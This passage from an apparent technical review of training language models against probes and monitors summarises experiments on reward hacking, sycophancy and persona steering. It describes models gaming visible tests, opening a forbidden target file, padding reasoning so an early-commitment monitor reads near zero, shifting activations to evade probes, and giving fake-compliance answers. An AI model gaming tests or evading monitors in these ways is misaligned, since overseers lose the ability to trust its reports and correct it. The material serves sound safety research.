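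Accuracy before training was a poor guide to any of this. The team created artificial monitors by taking the true labels and flipping a random 10% or 30% of them. These matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because the model couldn't learn to exploit random errors. The arithmetic also favoured honest work in the 10% case:

- A successful hack earns 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that runs, and has a 90% chance of a penalty of 3. Its expected reward is 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8.
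- An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that runs, has about a 35% chance of earning another 3, and has a 10% chance of the penalty. Its expected reward is 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25.

A model trained against a real monitor could find hacks that the monitor usually misses. If it found one that the monitor had only a 20% chance of detecting, the expected reward for hacking would rise to 2.9, and the monitor's average accuracy before training would no longer matter.

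Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also led to more representation evasion. With the strongest, a large penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of the runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. With weak penalties, the models learned to hack without needing to evade the monitor.

One alternative is screening, which drops flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. Screening with probes completely prevented representation evasion, but the model could still learn from hacks that the probe missed, so some runs ended in semantic evasion. Screening made no difference for the judge.

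In the other two environments, the team then combined lower thresholds, easier problems, and screening by either a probe or a more capable judge. In the medical environment, hacking fell by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the judge reduced hacking by 86 points and the probe by only 9. The probe caught 68% of the bad examples it was trained on, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during the model's training.

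RLFR succeeded against hallucinations with a frozen reader, while the biography probe, which read the current model, failed. The choice of reader may not explain the different results, because the experiments differed in other ways too. Isolating its effect would require changing only the reader. Prasad and colleagues used a model three times as large and fitted their probes on the same kind of text that they trained on. They also rewarded resolving errors, whereas the biography environment rewarded adding detail.

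### When the monitor's score is near zero

A monitor's score can fail to show whether a penalty has worked, as Zhou and Tao (2026) show in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems with one test the model could see and others it could not. The model could earn the reward by writing a program that returned the expected result for the visible test and solved nothing else. Such programs could be identified because they failed the hidden tests.

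Two of their monitors tested whether the model settled on an answer early. Each cut off the model's written reasoning partway, made the model answer immediately, and checked how often this answer matched its final one. A model that plans to copy the expected result can settle on its answer at once, so early agreement is suspicious. One monitor used five cuts, and the other used a single cut after a quarter of the reasoning. Before training, they separated hacks from honest solutions with AUROCs of 0.751 and 0.732.

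Zhou and Tao trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed. At the end, the median monitor score was zero in all six runs, but the share of responses that hacked the test varied enormously:

| Monitor | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 16% | 94% | 88% |
| One cut | 93% | 13% | 9% |

The models with high hacking rates had learned to delay the answer. In one run, all 128 sampled responses began with a sentence about carefully reading the tests, and the model then hacked the visible test in 120 of them. The monitor found no early commitment because this filler pushed the answer past the cutoff points. A model could therefore score zero whether it rarely hacked or nearly always did.

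Six runs show that the score can mislead, but they are too few to estimate how often it would. The problem may be worse in this setup than elsewhere, because the penalty depended only on whether a response committed earlier than other responses to the same problem. This always encouraged the model to commit later, which was easy to do.

The third monitor, a probe, failed for a simpler reason: it read the activation at a different point during training than in the test before training. In the test, it read the activation at the end of the program and had an AUROC of 0.775. During training, the software first added a question about whether the model had answered truthfully, with the answer "Yes", and the probe read the activation after that. Its score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step, and 95–97% of the final responses were hacks, close to the 98% in a run without a monitor.

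This result is little evidence of how well a working probe would have done, since the score gave the training almost nothing to act on. The mistake is easy to make, but a developer can easily catch it by running known hacks through the exact training setup and checking that they score higher than honest answers. Even a monitor that passes this check could fail later, so Zhou and Tao conclude that developers also need a behavioural test outside the training loop, like the hidden tests in their experiment.

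### Editing activations during training

Some methods change the activations directly instead of penalising a score. Preventative steering adds the direction of an unwanted trait during training and stops adding it afterwards. This sounds backwards, but suppose that fitting the training data requires a value of 5 along the direction, and the model starts at 0:

| Steering during training | What the weights must contribute | Value once steering stops |
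|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Add 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 5 | 10 | 10 |

Adding the direction during training produces the trait that the data would otherwise teach, so the weights don't need to change to produce it. If the direction is subtracted instead, the weights change to compensate, and the trait is stronger once the steering ends. Real training follows this pattern less closely, because a model can often fit its data in several ways.

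Fel and colleagues used preventative steering to reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3, with moderate success. For the same reduction in sycophancy, it kept more of the benefits of preference learning than filtering the data or adding a probe penalty to the reward. Those two methods did about as well as just lowering the learning rate.

There is also some evidence that steering a model away from a misaligned persona during training can backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on harmful medical data. Steering away from the persona raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to about 51%, while steering with a random direction of the same size lowered it. Ablating the persona direction also reduced misalignment. The increase is consistent with the weights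 compensating for the steering, but each condition was run only once.

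## Training on what a model expresses and what it relies on

Before training a model away from a concept, a developer has to decide what the model should stop doing with it. Fel and colleagues, at Goodfire, distinguish rules about expression, which limit whether the concept appears in the model's outputs or activations, from rules about reliance, which limit whether the model's decision depends on the concept.

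Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. The model can refuse only if it detects that the request is harmful, so its activations have to represent harmfulness and its decision has to depend on that representation. Its answer should still contain nothing harmful. A model that scores job applications, by contrast, may represent an applicant's gender, for instance to write "she" in a summary, but its score should not depend on gender.

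| Concept | May the activations represent it? | May the output contain it? | May the decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, for a chatbot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gender, for a model that scores applications | Yes | Yes, in a summary | No |

A training rule that removed all information about harmfulness from the chatbot's activations would damage the model, because it could no longer distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

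What a model expresses and what it relies on also need different measurements. Anyone who reads the chatbot's answer can judge whether it contains harmful content. But we can't tell from an application and its score whether gender affected the score. We also need to know what the score would have been if only the gender had been different.

### Penalising expression with probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used probes as the only signal for making models safer, to test whether probes could instil good behaviour in a model that lacked it. For harmfulness, they started from two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no safeguards of its own, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been disabled by ablating a direction. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning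 before it answers.

They fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, and gave every token in an answer the label of the whole answer. Each training step then worked like this:

1. The model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe scores the activation of every token in these answers.
3. The training program computes a loss from the scores, adds a penalty for changing on ordinary tasks, and adjusts a LoRA adapter to lower the total.
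4. In one version, the team then runs the labelled answers through the changed model and continues fitting the probe on the new activations. In the other, the probe stays frozen.

For each token, the loss is a hinge loss:

max(0, 1 + score)

A positive score means that the probe classifies the token as harmful.

| Probe score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 |

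The loss pushes the score down to −1 and then stops. It constrains only which side of the boundary the activation is on, not its exact position. A loss that never quite reaches zero gave very similar results.

The complete objective is to minimise

average hinge loss + β × KL(starting model ‖ current model)

with β set to 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. The KL term covers only answers to ordinary, harmless requests. It therefore discourages the model from changing on those, while leaving it free to change its answers to harmful ones.

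The gradient passes through the probe into the model, so training can lower the score of a text by changing its activations. With a frozen probe, this is mostly what happened. The hinge loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations of harmful and harmless answers had all moved in the same direction, as in this example:

| | Score of a harmful answer | Score of a harmless answer | Hinge loss on the harmful answer |
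|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| After every score falls by 4 | −2 | −6 | 0 |

The two answers are as far apart as before, but both are now on the harmless side of the old boundary. Refitting the probe can move the boundary to −4 on the old scale, so that the harmful answer is penalised again. Shifting all answers equally then no longer lowers the loss. To keep the loss low, the model has to make the activations of its own answers resemble those of the harmless examples. This also changes its text, because it computes each next token from these activations.

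The table gives the average harmfulness of answers to 40 requests that the team had not used for training or choosing a checkpoint. One attack adds to the request a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. The other is a prefill, where the attacker writes the start of the answer. For comparison, the team also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference learning.

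| Model and training | Plain request | Added string | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, DPO on 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama without refusals, before training | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
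| Llama, DPO on 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Llama, frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Llama, updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Llama, 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With 16 probes, a token counts as harmful if any probe fires, so the model has to avoid triggering any of them. But the number and shape of the probes mattered much less than whether the team kept refitting them. Fitting new probes from scratch after every step also worked.

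The team chose checkpoints where utility, the average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, was at least 95% of its starting value. Individual scores changed more than the average. In the Llama model with 16 probes, mathematics rose from 0.50 to 0.56 and instruction-following fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Each test had only 100 items, so these differences could easily be noise.

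### Recipes instead of refusals

At the selected checkpoints, the trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Most of their other harmless answers fell into three groups. Some redirected the request to something benign. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama model said that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Some answers pretended to comply. For example, one script for secretly mining cryptocurrency called functions that don't exist. Others were broken text, such as an answer that promised a strategy for posting fake reviews and then counted from 1 to 61. Broken text was especially common with Mistral.

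This is a natural result of penalising expression alone, because the loss penalises harmful content in the answer but doesn't favour a clear refusal over a recipe or a list of numbers. Starting from models that didn't refuse probably contributed, since refusing would have been an easy way to get a low score. A low harmfulness score is therefore weak evidence of a good answer. Someone who receives the fake script might not realise that the model has declined to help.

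The models trained with updated probes answered without refusing, which made them less vulnerable to ablation of the refusal direction. Ablation raised the harmfulness of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed theirs by no more than 0.07. However, further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the ordinary Llama model stayed at about 0.12. The probe training had changed only a small adapter, and the team suspects, but did not test, that later fine-tuning overrode it. A developer who used this method would have to apply it last or repeat it after every later round of training.

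### Results for honesty

For honesty, Libon and colleagues trained probes on examples of a model following instructions to be honest or to deceive, and summed the losses from 16 layers. They then tested the model on 100 items from MASK, where an answer given under pressure counts as dishonest if it contradicts what the model says when asked plainly.

| Training | Share of honest answers |
|---|---|
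| None | 0.47 |
| One updated linear probe | 0.63 |
| 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.70 |
| 16 updated linear probes | 0.75 |

The trained model's answers stayed coherent. One prompt asked for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, with real evidence from whistleblowers. The original model invented a memo and several witnesses. The trained model replied that the dinosaur was real and that no credible evidence suggested otherwise. Another prompt cast the model as a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and asked whether members had targeted critics, allowing only yes or no. The original model said no, although it said yes when asked outside the role. The trained model said yes in the role.

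The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because the team chose each checkpoint for having the highest honesty on these same 100 items, which favours lucky results. For harmfulness, by contrast, they chose checkpoints on one set of requests and tested on another. The training examples and MASK also both concern lies that a prompt encourages, and the experiments with AISI's model organisms showed that success on such lies is a poor predictor of success on lies a model has learned in training.

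After training, the team fitted fresh linear probes to the selected checkpoints. Their AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. In one answer, where the model had turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe, a fresh probe still gave its highest score to the word "bomb". So training had not erased either concept, and a developer with labelled examples could still build a working detector. On MASK, though, fresh probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, and a probe on the original model had done little better (0.73). (The next section examines how far this kind of readability extends.)

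### From a counterfactual question to a penalty

A rule about reliance concerns whether the answer would change if the concept changed. To measure this with a number that training can reduce, we split the model at one layer. The part before the split produces an activation *z*, and the part after it turns *z* into a score *s*(*z*), such as an applicant's suitability. We scale the concept's direction *v* to length 1, so *z·v* is the amount of the concept in the activation.

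To ask what would happen without the concept, we ablate it and compare the scores:

*s*(*z*) − *s*(*z* − (*z·v*)*v*)

If the rest of the model is linear, so that *s*(*z*) = *w·z*, this difference is exactly

(*w·v*) × (*z·v*)

The first factor is how much the score changes when the concept increases by one unit. The second is how many units of the concept are present. A real network isn't linear, so we replace the first factor with the gradient of the score along *v*, which measures the effect of a very small change. This gives the quantity called Gradient × Input:

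(gradient of *s* along *v*) × (*z·v*)

It can be positive for one applicant and negative for another, so Fel and colleagues square it before averaging over the examples. They then multiply the average by a number λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, and add the result to the ordinary training loss.

Take *z* = (2, 1) and *w* = (1, 3), with the concept along *v* = (1, 0). The score is 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. Without the concept, the activation would be (0, 1) and the score would be 3. The concept therefore contributes 2, and Gradient × Input agrees, since *w·v* = 1 and *z·v* = 2. The penalty is 2² = 4. Training can bring it to zero in two ways:

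| | *w* | *z* | Score | Concept in the activation | Gradient × Input | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The model ignores the concept | (0, 3) | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The model no longer encodes the concept | (1, 3) | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the score is the same and does not depend on the concept. But a probe along *v* continues to work only if the model ignores the concept without erasing it.

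Which of these happens can depend on where training starts. Suppose gradient descent on the penalty alone takes tiny steps and can adjust both factors directly. If the factors are *a* = *w·v* and *c* = *z·v*, the penalty is *a*²*c*², and *c*² − *a*² stays constant during training. In the example it starts at 4 − 1 = 3, so training ends with *a* = 0 and *c* = √3, or about 1.73. The model has stopped using the concept but still encodes most of it. If training started with *a* = 2 and *c* = 1 instead, it would end with *c* = 0 and erase the concept.

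A developer can rule out the second route by treating *z·v* as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Training then doesn't directly push the model to remove the concept from the activation. Fel and colleagues tested this in an image model by varying how much of the gradient passed through *z·v*. The original probe kept working when little of the gradient passed through, but abruptly failed past a critical amount.

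That experiment used photographs of birds in which every waterbird appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land, so the model could not learn from the labels whether to use the bird or the background. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. Penalties for relying on the background raised it to between 93% and 97.7%. This is strong evidence that such a penalty can supply information that the training data lack, although a watery background is much easier to specify than dishonesty.

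### Choosing the direction

How well the penalty works depends on the direction, and the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one to penalize. The six lies and honest responses used to introduce probes illustrate this. The fitted probe, with weights (1, −1), separated them perfectly, but the average change from honest responses to lies was (3, 1). Suppose the rest of the model has weights *w* = (1, 1). Moving the activation along the probe's direction doesn't change the model's score, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so a penalty along that direction would be zero. Yet moving the activation by (3, 1), the average change from honest responses to lies, changes the score by 4.

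A fitted probe may subtract some coordinates to cancel noise, which helps detection but makes its weights weak evidence of how the activation moves when the concept changes. The difference of means estimates that movement if the two sets of examples are otherwise alike. On the bird photographs, with the image encoder fixed, penalising the difference-of-means direction gave about 90% accuracy on the worst combination, compared with about 80% for a fitted probe.

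Gradient × Input can also miss reliance when the model is not linear. Suppose a model rejects an applicant whenever the concept exceeds 1, and the current value is 2. A small change in the value does not change the decision, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero, even though removing the concept would reverse the decision. Comparing the score before and after ablation would detect this reliance. Fel and colleagues tested several such alternatives, including replacing one example's concept value with another's. For a linear model, they prove that all these penalties lead to the same solutions whenever the model can do its task equally well without the concept.

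### Sycophancy in OLMo

Fel and colleagues then applied the penalty to the rise in sycophancy that OLMo 3 shows during preference learning. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model multiple-choice questions and objected to its answers, for example by telling it to admit its mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that the model then changed.

Filtering the data had barely helped, apparently because there was no group of sycophantic examples to remove. A language model judge rated the rejected answers as more sycophantic than the preferred ones, so the few visible examples should, if anything, have taught the model to be less sycophantic. The text that most strongly activated the sycophancy direction was mostly sentence boundaries, formatting and stock phrases, much like the text that activated a random direction.

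The model can still learn sycophancy if nearly every pair pushes it very slightly in that direction. If 125,000 pairs contributed equally, removing 30,000 would leave 76% of the push. In one run, the average difference between preferred and rejected answers had a cosine similarity below 0.1 with the original sycophancy direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Such a small overlap would be hard to notice in any single pair, but it could add up over the run's 975 training steps.

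A penalty on reliance doesn't require anyone to find the bad examples. Here, the score *s* was the preference margin, or how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the rejected one. The penalty discouraged the model from widening this margin by using the sycophancy direction, but not by using other differences between the answers, such as correct reasoning. The team computed the direction from the model before preference learning, by contrasting replies that gave in to an objection with replies that held firm. As a check, they steered the model along it and could move the sycophancy rate anywhere from 0% to 90%.

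With Gradient × Input, sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference learning, while the average score on six benchmarks rose about as much as in ordinary training. The method worked on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 and on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with values of λ between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because ordinary training raised its sycophancy less and so there was less to prevent.

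Other reliance penalties, including random noise and swapped concept values, did not work here, although they had done well on the bird photographs. The team suspects that these penalties work only when individual examples show some trace of the behaviour. The penalties are provably equivalent in linear models, but this does not guarantee that they are equivalent in language models.

The original sycophancy direction became somewhat less reliable as a detector. Its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, so the chance of ranking a sycophantic reply below a firm one rose from 1.9% to 6.9%. A newly fitted linear probe still separated the replies perfectly, but this was an easy test for it because the sycophantic replies began with phrases such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake". A probe could score perfectly by detecting the apology, and might still miss a model that gives in without saying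 so.

The team also tried to locate the change within the network. They copied five consecutive layers from the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty into the one trained normally. The best choice of layers, just before or around the layer with the penalty, reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy. Copying single layers from after the penalty reproduced none. The important changes therefore seem to be in the earlier layers, which write the activation. If the model had simply learned to ignore the concept, we would expect them in the later layers, which read it. The model hadn't erased the concept either, since it was still readable. Ordinary preference learning may teach the earlier layers to write a stronger signal to give in when a user objects, and the penalty may have prevented this.

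### Supplying or deleting a concept during training

A penalty competes with the training task when the data reward the concept it discourages. Training then produces a compromise and still favors ways around the penalty. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes and compares two methods from 2025 that instead edit the activations during training. Preventative steering, from Chen and colleagues, adds the concept's direction during fine-tuning. Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues, removes the concept's direction in the forward pass, so later layers never receive the concept, and in the backward pass, so the gradient has no component along that direction.

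Suppose again that fitting the data requires a value of 5 along the concept's direction, and that the model starts at 0. Let the training loss be half the squared gap between the actual value and 5, and compare a penalty of half the squared value:

| Method | Value the model learns | Gap left during training | Reason to encode the concept another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | No |
| Penalty | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
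| Adding 5 during training | 0 | 0 | No |
| Deleting the direction during training | 0 | 5 | Yes |

Preventative steering removes the incentive to learn the concept, because the steered model already fits the data. Deletion blocks one way of learning the concept but leaves the incentive in place, so it works best when the model has another, harmless way to fit the data.

A model can often fit its training data without learning the unwanted trait. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) points out that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as bad medical advice, can learn just that narrow task or become harmful in general. Both outcomes fit the training data, so the task loss does not determine which one the model learns. If training deletes the direction for general harmfulness, being harmful no longer helps the model fit the data, but learning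 the narrow task still does. If training supplies the direction instead, the model doesn't need to learn general harmfulness. Both edits change how the model generalises without working against its success on the training data.

Fel and colleagues use a linear model to show a limit of each method. If training deletes the first coordinate in the earlier example with weights *w* = (1, 3), the weight of 1 gets no gradient and stays at 1. Once the deletion stops, the model relies on the concept as much as it did before training. Deletion can therefore keep a model from learning to use a concept, but it cannot undo existing reliance. Preventative steering adds the same vector to every activation, which changes every score by the same amount. A linear model can cancel this by adjusting a constant, without changing its weights. Steering can therefore supply a trait that every training example requires,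 but it may do little about a concept that the model should use in some cases and ignore in others.

### Evidence on the two methods

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model on harmful medical data. Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of its answers to other questions misaligned. When they deleted the persona's directions during fine-tuning, none of 2,100 answers were misaligned. Deleting the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%, so the effect depended on which directions were deleted. A second pass through the data could have given the model time to learn the misalignment another way, but the rate rose only to 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the deletion.

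Riché and colleagues note that a method could achieve a low rate of misalignment by preventing the model from generalising at all, which a developer rarely wants. They therefore used training data that teach one wanted and one unwanted trait, both of which could generalise. In one case, the data were bad advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned in other ways.

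Preventative steering balanced the two traits better than concept ablation did, on average across nine such setups. A newer method, which attaches a removable adapter already trained to show the unwanted trait, suppressed that trait more strongly. The training loss started lower with this adapter attached, which supports the idea that supplying a trait reduces the pressure to learn it. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect. But results varied a lot between setups, and the averages are too uncertain to rank the methods with confidence.

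Preventative steering can also have side effects that a test of general ability doesn't reveal. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, with and without steering. Fine-tuning without steering produced the trait in 89–100% of cases. The table shows how much of the trait remained with the strongest steering, and how often the model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

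| Trait | Model | Trait left with steering | Compliance without steering | Compliance with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| | Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| | Qwen 2.5 14B | 76% | 48% | 48% |

Much of each trait remained, perhaps because the steering was too weak. In the example above, adding 3 where the data require 5 would leave the model to learn the other 2. Riché and colleagues used a strength of 5, while Tang and colleagues stopped at 3. However, strengths aren't strictly comparable between experiments.

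The steering meant to prevent hallucination had a much larger effect on compliance with harmful requests than on hallucination. One reason may be that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and the steering prevented some of this damage. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of runs, so these shifts could not be detected from that test. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small changes in the sycophancy rows could be noise. Results also differed between safety tests. For the 14-billion-parameter model steered against sycophancy, compliance was unchanged on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on another set of unsafe requests.

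## Whether a concept stays readable after training

Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it. If a probe's score falls during training, the model may be misbehaving less, or the probe may no longer detect the misbehavior. Researchers test after training whether the concept is still readable in the model, and the result depends on which detector they use. In the sycophancy experiment with OLMo 3, for example, a refitted probe detected sycophancy better than the original direction did.

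### Five levels of monitoring

To make claims about monitorability comparable, Fel and colleagues define five levels. Each level lets the researcher change more of the original probe.

| Level | Detector | What may differ from the original probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | Nothing |
| 2 | A refitted linear probe at the same layer | The direction |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | The direction and the shape of the boundary |
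| 4 | A probe at another layer | The layer as well |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | Everything |

A developer who runs a probe on live traffic depends on level 1. If only level 2 holds, the deployed probe has become unreliable, and nobody will know until someone tests it. Refitting the probe is easy for harmful text, because the developer can run the old labelled examples through the trained model. It is much harder for lies the model learned in training, which rarely come with labels.

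Success at level 5 is not evidence that the trained model represents the concept at all, because a second model can recognise a harmful answer from the trained model's words alone.

### Three changes in the representation

Suppose that before training, a concept's presence adds (2, 0) to the activation, so the original probe only has to read the first coordinate. Fel and colleagues observed three changes that can make such a probe fail.

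The concept can move to a new direction. If its presence now adds (0, 2), the first coordinate is the same with and without it, and the original probe does no better than chance. A refitted linear probe reads the second coordinate and works as well as the old one did.

The concept can also disappear from the layer. Activations for inputs with and without the concept then look alike, so no probe at that layer, however flexible, can tell them apart.

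Finally, the concept can survive in nonlinear form. Take four activations, two with the concept and two without:

| Activation | Concept | Product of the coordinates | Size of the sum minus size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | present | 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| (−1, −1) | present | 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| (1, −1) | absent | −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| (−1, 1) | absent | −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Both classes have the average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. Fitting a linear probe doesn't help either. It gives the point (*x*, *y*) the score

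*w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *b*

and the scores of the two points with the concept add up to 2*b*, as do the scores of the two points without it. If the probe put the first pair above a threshold and the second pair below it, the first sum would have to be larger. No linear probe can therefore separate the classes, and in fact every one has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But the product of the coordinates separates them perfectly, and a nonlinear probe can compute it.

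The next layer of the network can do this too. Many networks use units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and two such units together give the size of a number without its sign. The last column of the table depends only on these sizes, so a later layer can turn the product back into something a linear probe can read.

| Change at the layer | Original probe | Refitted linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Probe at another layer |
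|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept moves | Fails | Works | Works | Works if refitted |
| The concept becomes nonlinear | Fails | Fails | Works | Works once a later layer has decoded it |
| The concept disappears | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works only if another layer holds it |

Reading a concept with a nonlinear probe is weaker evidence that the model uses it than reading it with a linear probe. For example, if one coordinate of the activations recorded whether the user was a doctor and another recorded whether the text was in French, a nonlinear probe could detect whether both were true or both were false, even if the model never compared them.

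Fel and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. For instance, a model could spread a concept over several layers or tokens, and finding it might require another kind of detector.

### Evidence from an image classifier

The clearest examples of all three changes come from the bird photographs, where the background always matched the bird in training. The team trained on 2,066 of these images and tested on 256 other birds, each shown once on land and once on water. The reliance penalties produced their large gains in accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background in DINOv2, a pretrained image model, when all its weights could change and the penalty was applied at the last layer.

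In this setup, a penalty on a fixed direction improved accuracy somewhat, but the model's representation of the background moved to a new direction that the penalty didn't cover. The team then recomputed the difference-of-means direction during training. With updates every 50 steps, accuracy on the worst combination rose from about 85% to about 95% and stayed there. With updates only every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background grew back between updates.

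A small linear model explains why a concept moves so readily. Let a matrix *W* turn the input into an activation, let *P* delete one direction from it, and let weights *w* turn the rest into a prediction:

prediction = *w* · *P*(*W* × input)

Suppose *P* has just deleted the direction that carried a forbidden input. The predictions are now worse, so training has a reason to bring that input back. Each training step changes how *W* encodes the forbidden input by

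step size × average of (error × forbidden input) × *Pw*

where the error is the target minus the prediction, and *Pw* is the part of *w* that remains after the deletion. This expression doesn't depend on how strongly the model encodes the input at that moment, so the encoding starts to grow back at once, even after a perfect deletion. If the original model multiplied the input by 2, the squared length of *Pw* is 1 and the step size is 0.01, then the first step restores a coefficient of 0.02, or 1% of the original. The deleted direction itself gets no gradient, so the old encoding stays as it was. The new one grows along *Pw*, the direction that the model already uses to read the permitted inputs.

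Whether the concept moves or disappears can depend on the penalty. Training can reduce the Gradient × Input penalty by erasing the concept. When training used this penalty and regularly updated the concept direction, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged. They stayed apart when the penalty applied only to the model's sensitivity to the concept. At the last layer, the penalties that produced the most accurate models were also the ones that reduced the original probe's accuracy to near chance.

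Whether a concept stays readable also depends on the architecture. In DINOv2, the best linear and nonlinear probes for the background both dropped in score from 0.98 to 0.84 under the Gradient × Input penalty. The nonlinear probe never scored more than 0.02 above the linear one, so the missing information was probably lost rather than stored in a nonlinear form. In ResNet-50, an older type of image network, a linear probe could read the background throughout training with the same penalty.

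The nonlinear case appeared when the team used LEACE, a method that edits activations so that two classes have the same average. They applied it at layer 9 of DINOv2 while the whole network kept training. The AUROCs for detecting the background at that layer were:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe | 0.44 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe | above 0.98 |

Someone who tried only linear probes would have concluded that the background was almost gone. Both linear probes worked again within two layers. The reliance penalties had no such effect at layer 9, where the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.0. Accuracies on the worst combination were between 85.9% and 93.8%.

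### Refitting too often or too rarely

Fel and colleagues also used a small artificial network to test how often a developer should update the deleted direction. The network had to predict a label from several permitted inputs and one forbidden input. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the forbidden input and 65.2% without it.

Updating the direction every 20 steps or less often gave the network time to build a new linear encoding. A linear probe explained 90–93% of the variation in the forbidden input. Deleting this encoding reduced the accuracy to about 50%, well below 65.2%, because the encoding shared a direction with the permitted inputs and deleting it also damaged them.

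When the deletion was updated at least every 10 steps, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation, but a nonlinear one explained 99%. Accuracy after a fresh deletion was 80%, so the network was still using the forbidden input almost as well as before, in a nonlinear form that linear deletion couldn't remove. The network had a weak version of this nonlinear code before any update, since ordinary layers produce one by accident. Training strengthened the code, and the next layer learned to use it.

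These figures come from one run. In a similar experiment with five runs, updating every 20 steps also led to a nonlinear code after about 600 steps, so the boundary between 10 and 20 steps does not always hold. When no nonlinear layer followed the deletion, the network could not use the code, and its accuracy fell to chance.

### Reward hacking with and without gradients through the probe

The team's cleanest comparison in language models concerns reward hacking. They trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave an interval containing the target, and the target itself was in a separate file that the model was told not to open. Without a penalty, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

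The penalty worked like this:

1. The model makes 32 attempts at the same problem.
2. A probe scores every token, and each attempt gets its highest token score.
3. The training program expresses this score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the 32 attempts.
4. It subtracts up to 0.4 times this number from the reward, which is 1 for solving the problem at the first try.

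Three versions of the method differed in where the activations came from and whether a gradient passed through the score. All three almost eliminated the cheating within about ten updates, and the share of honest solutions reached 96–98%. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

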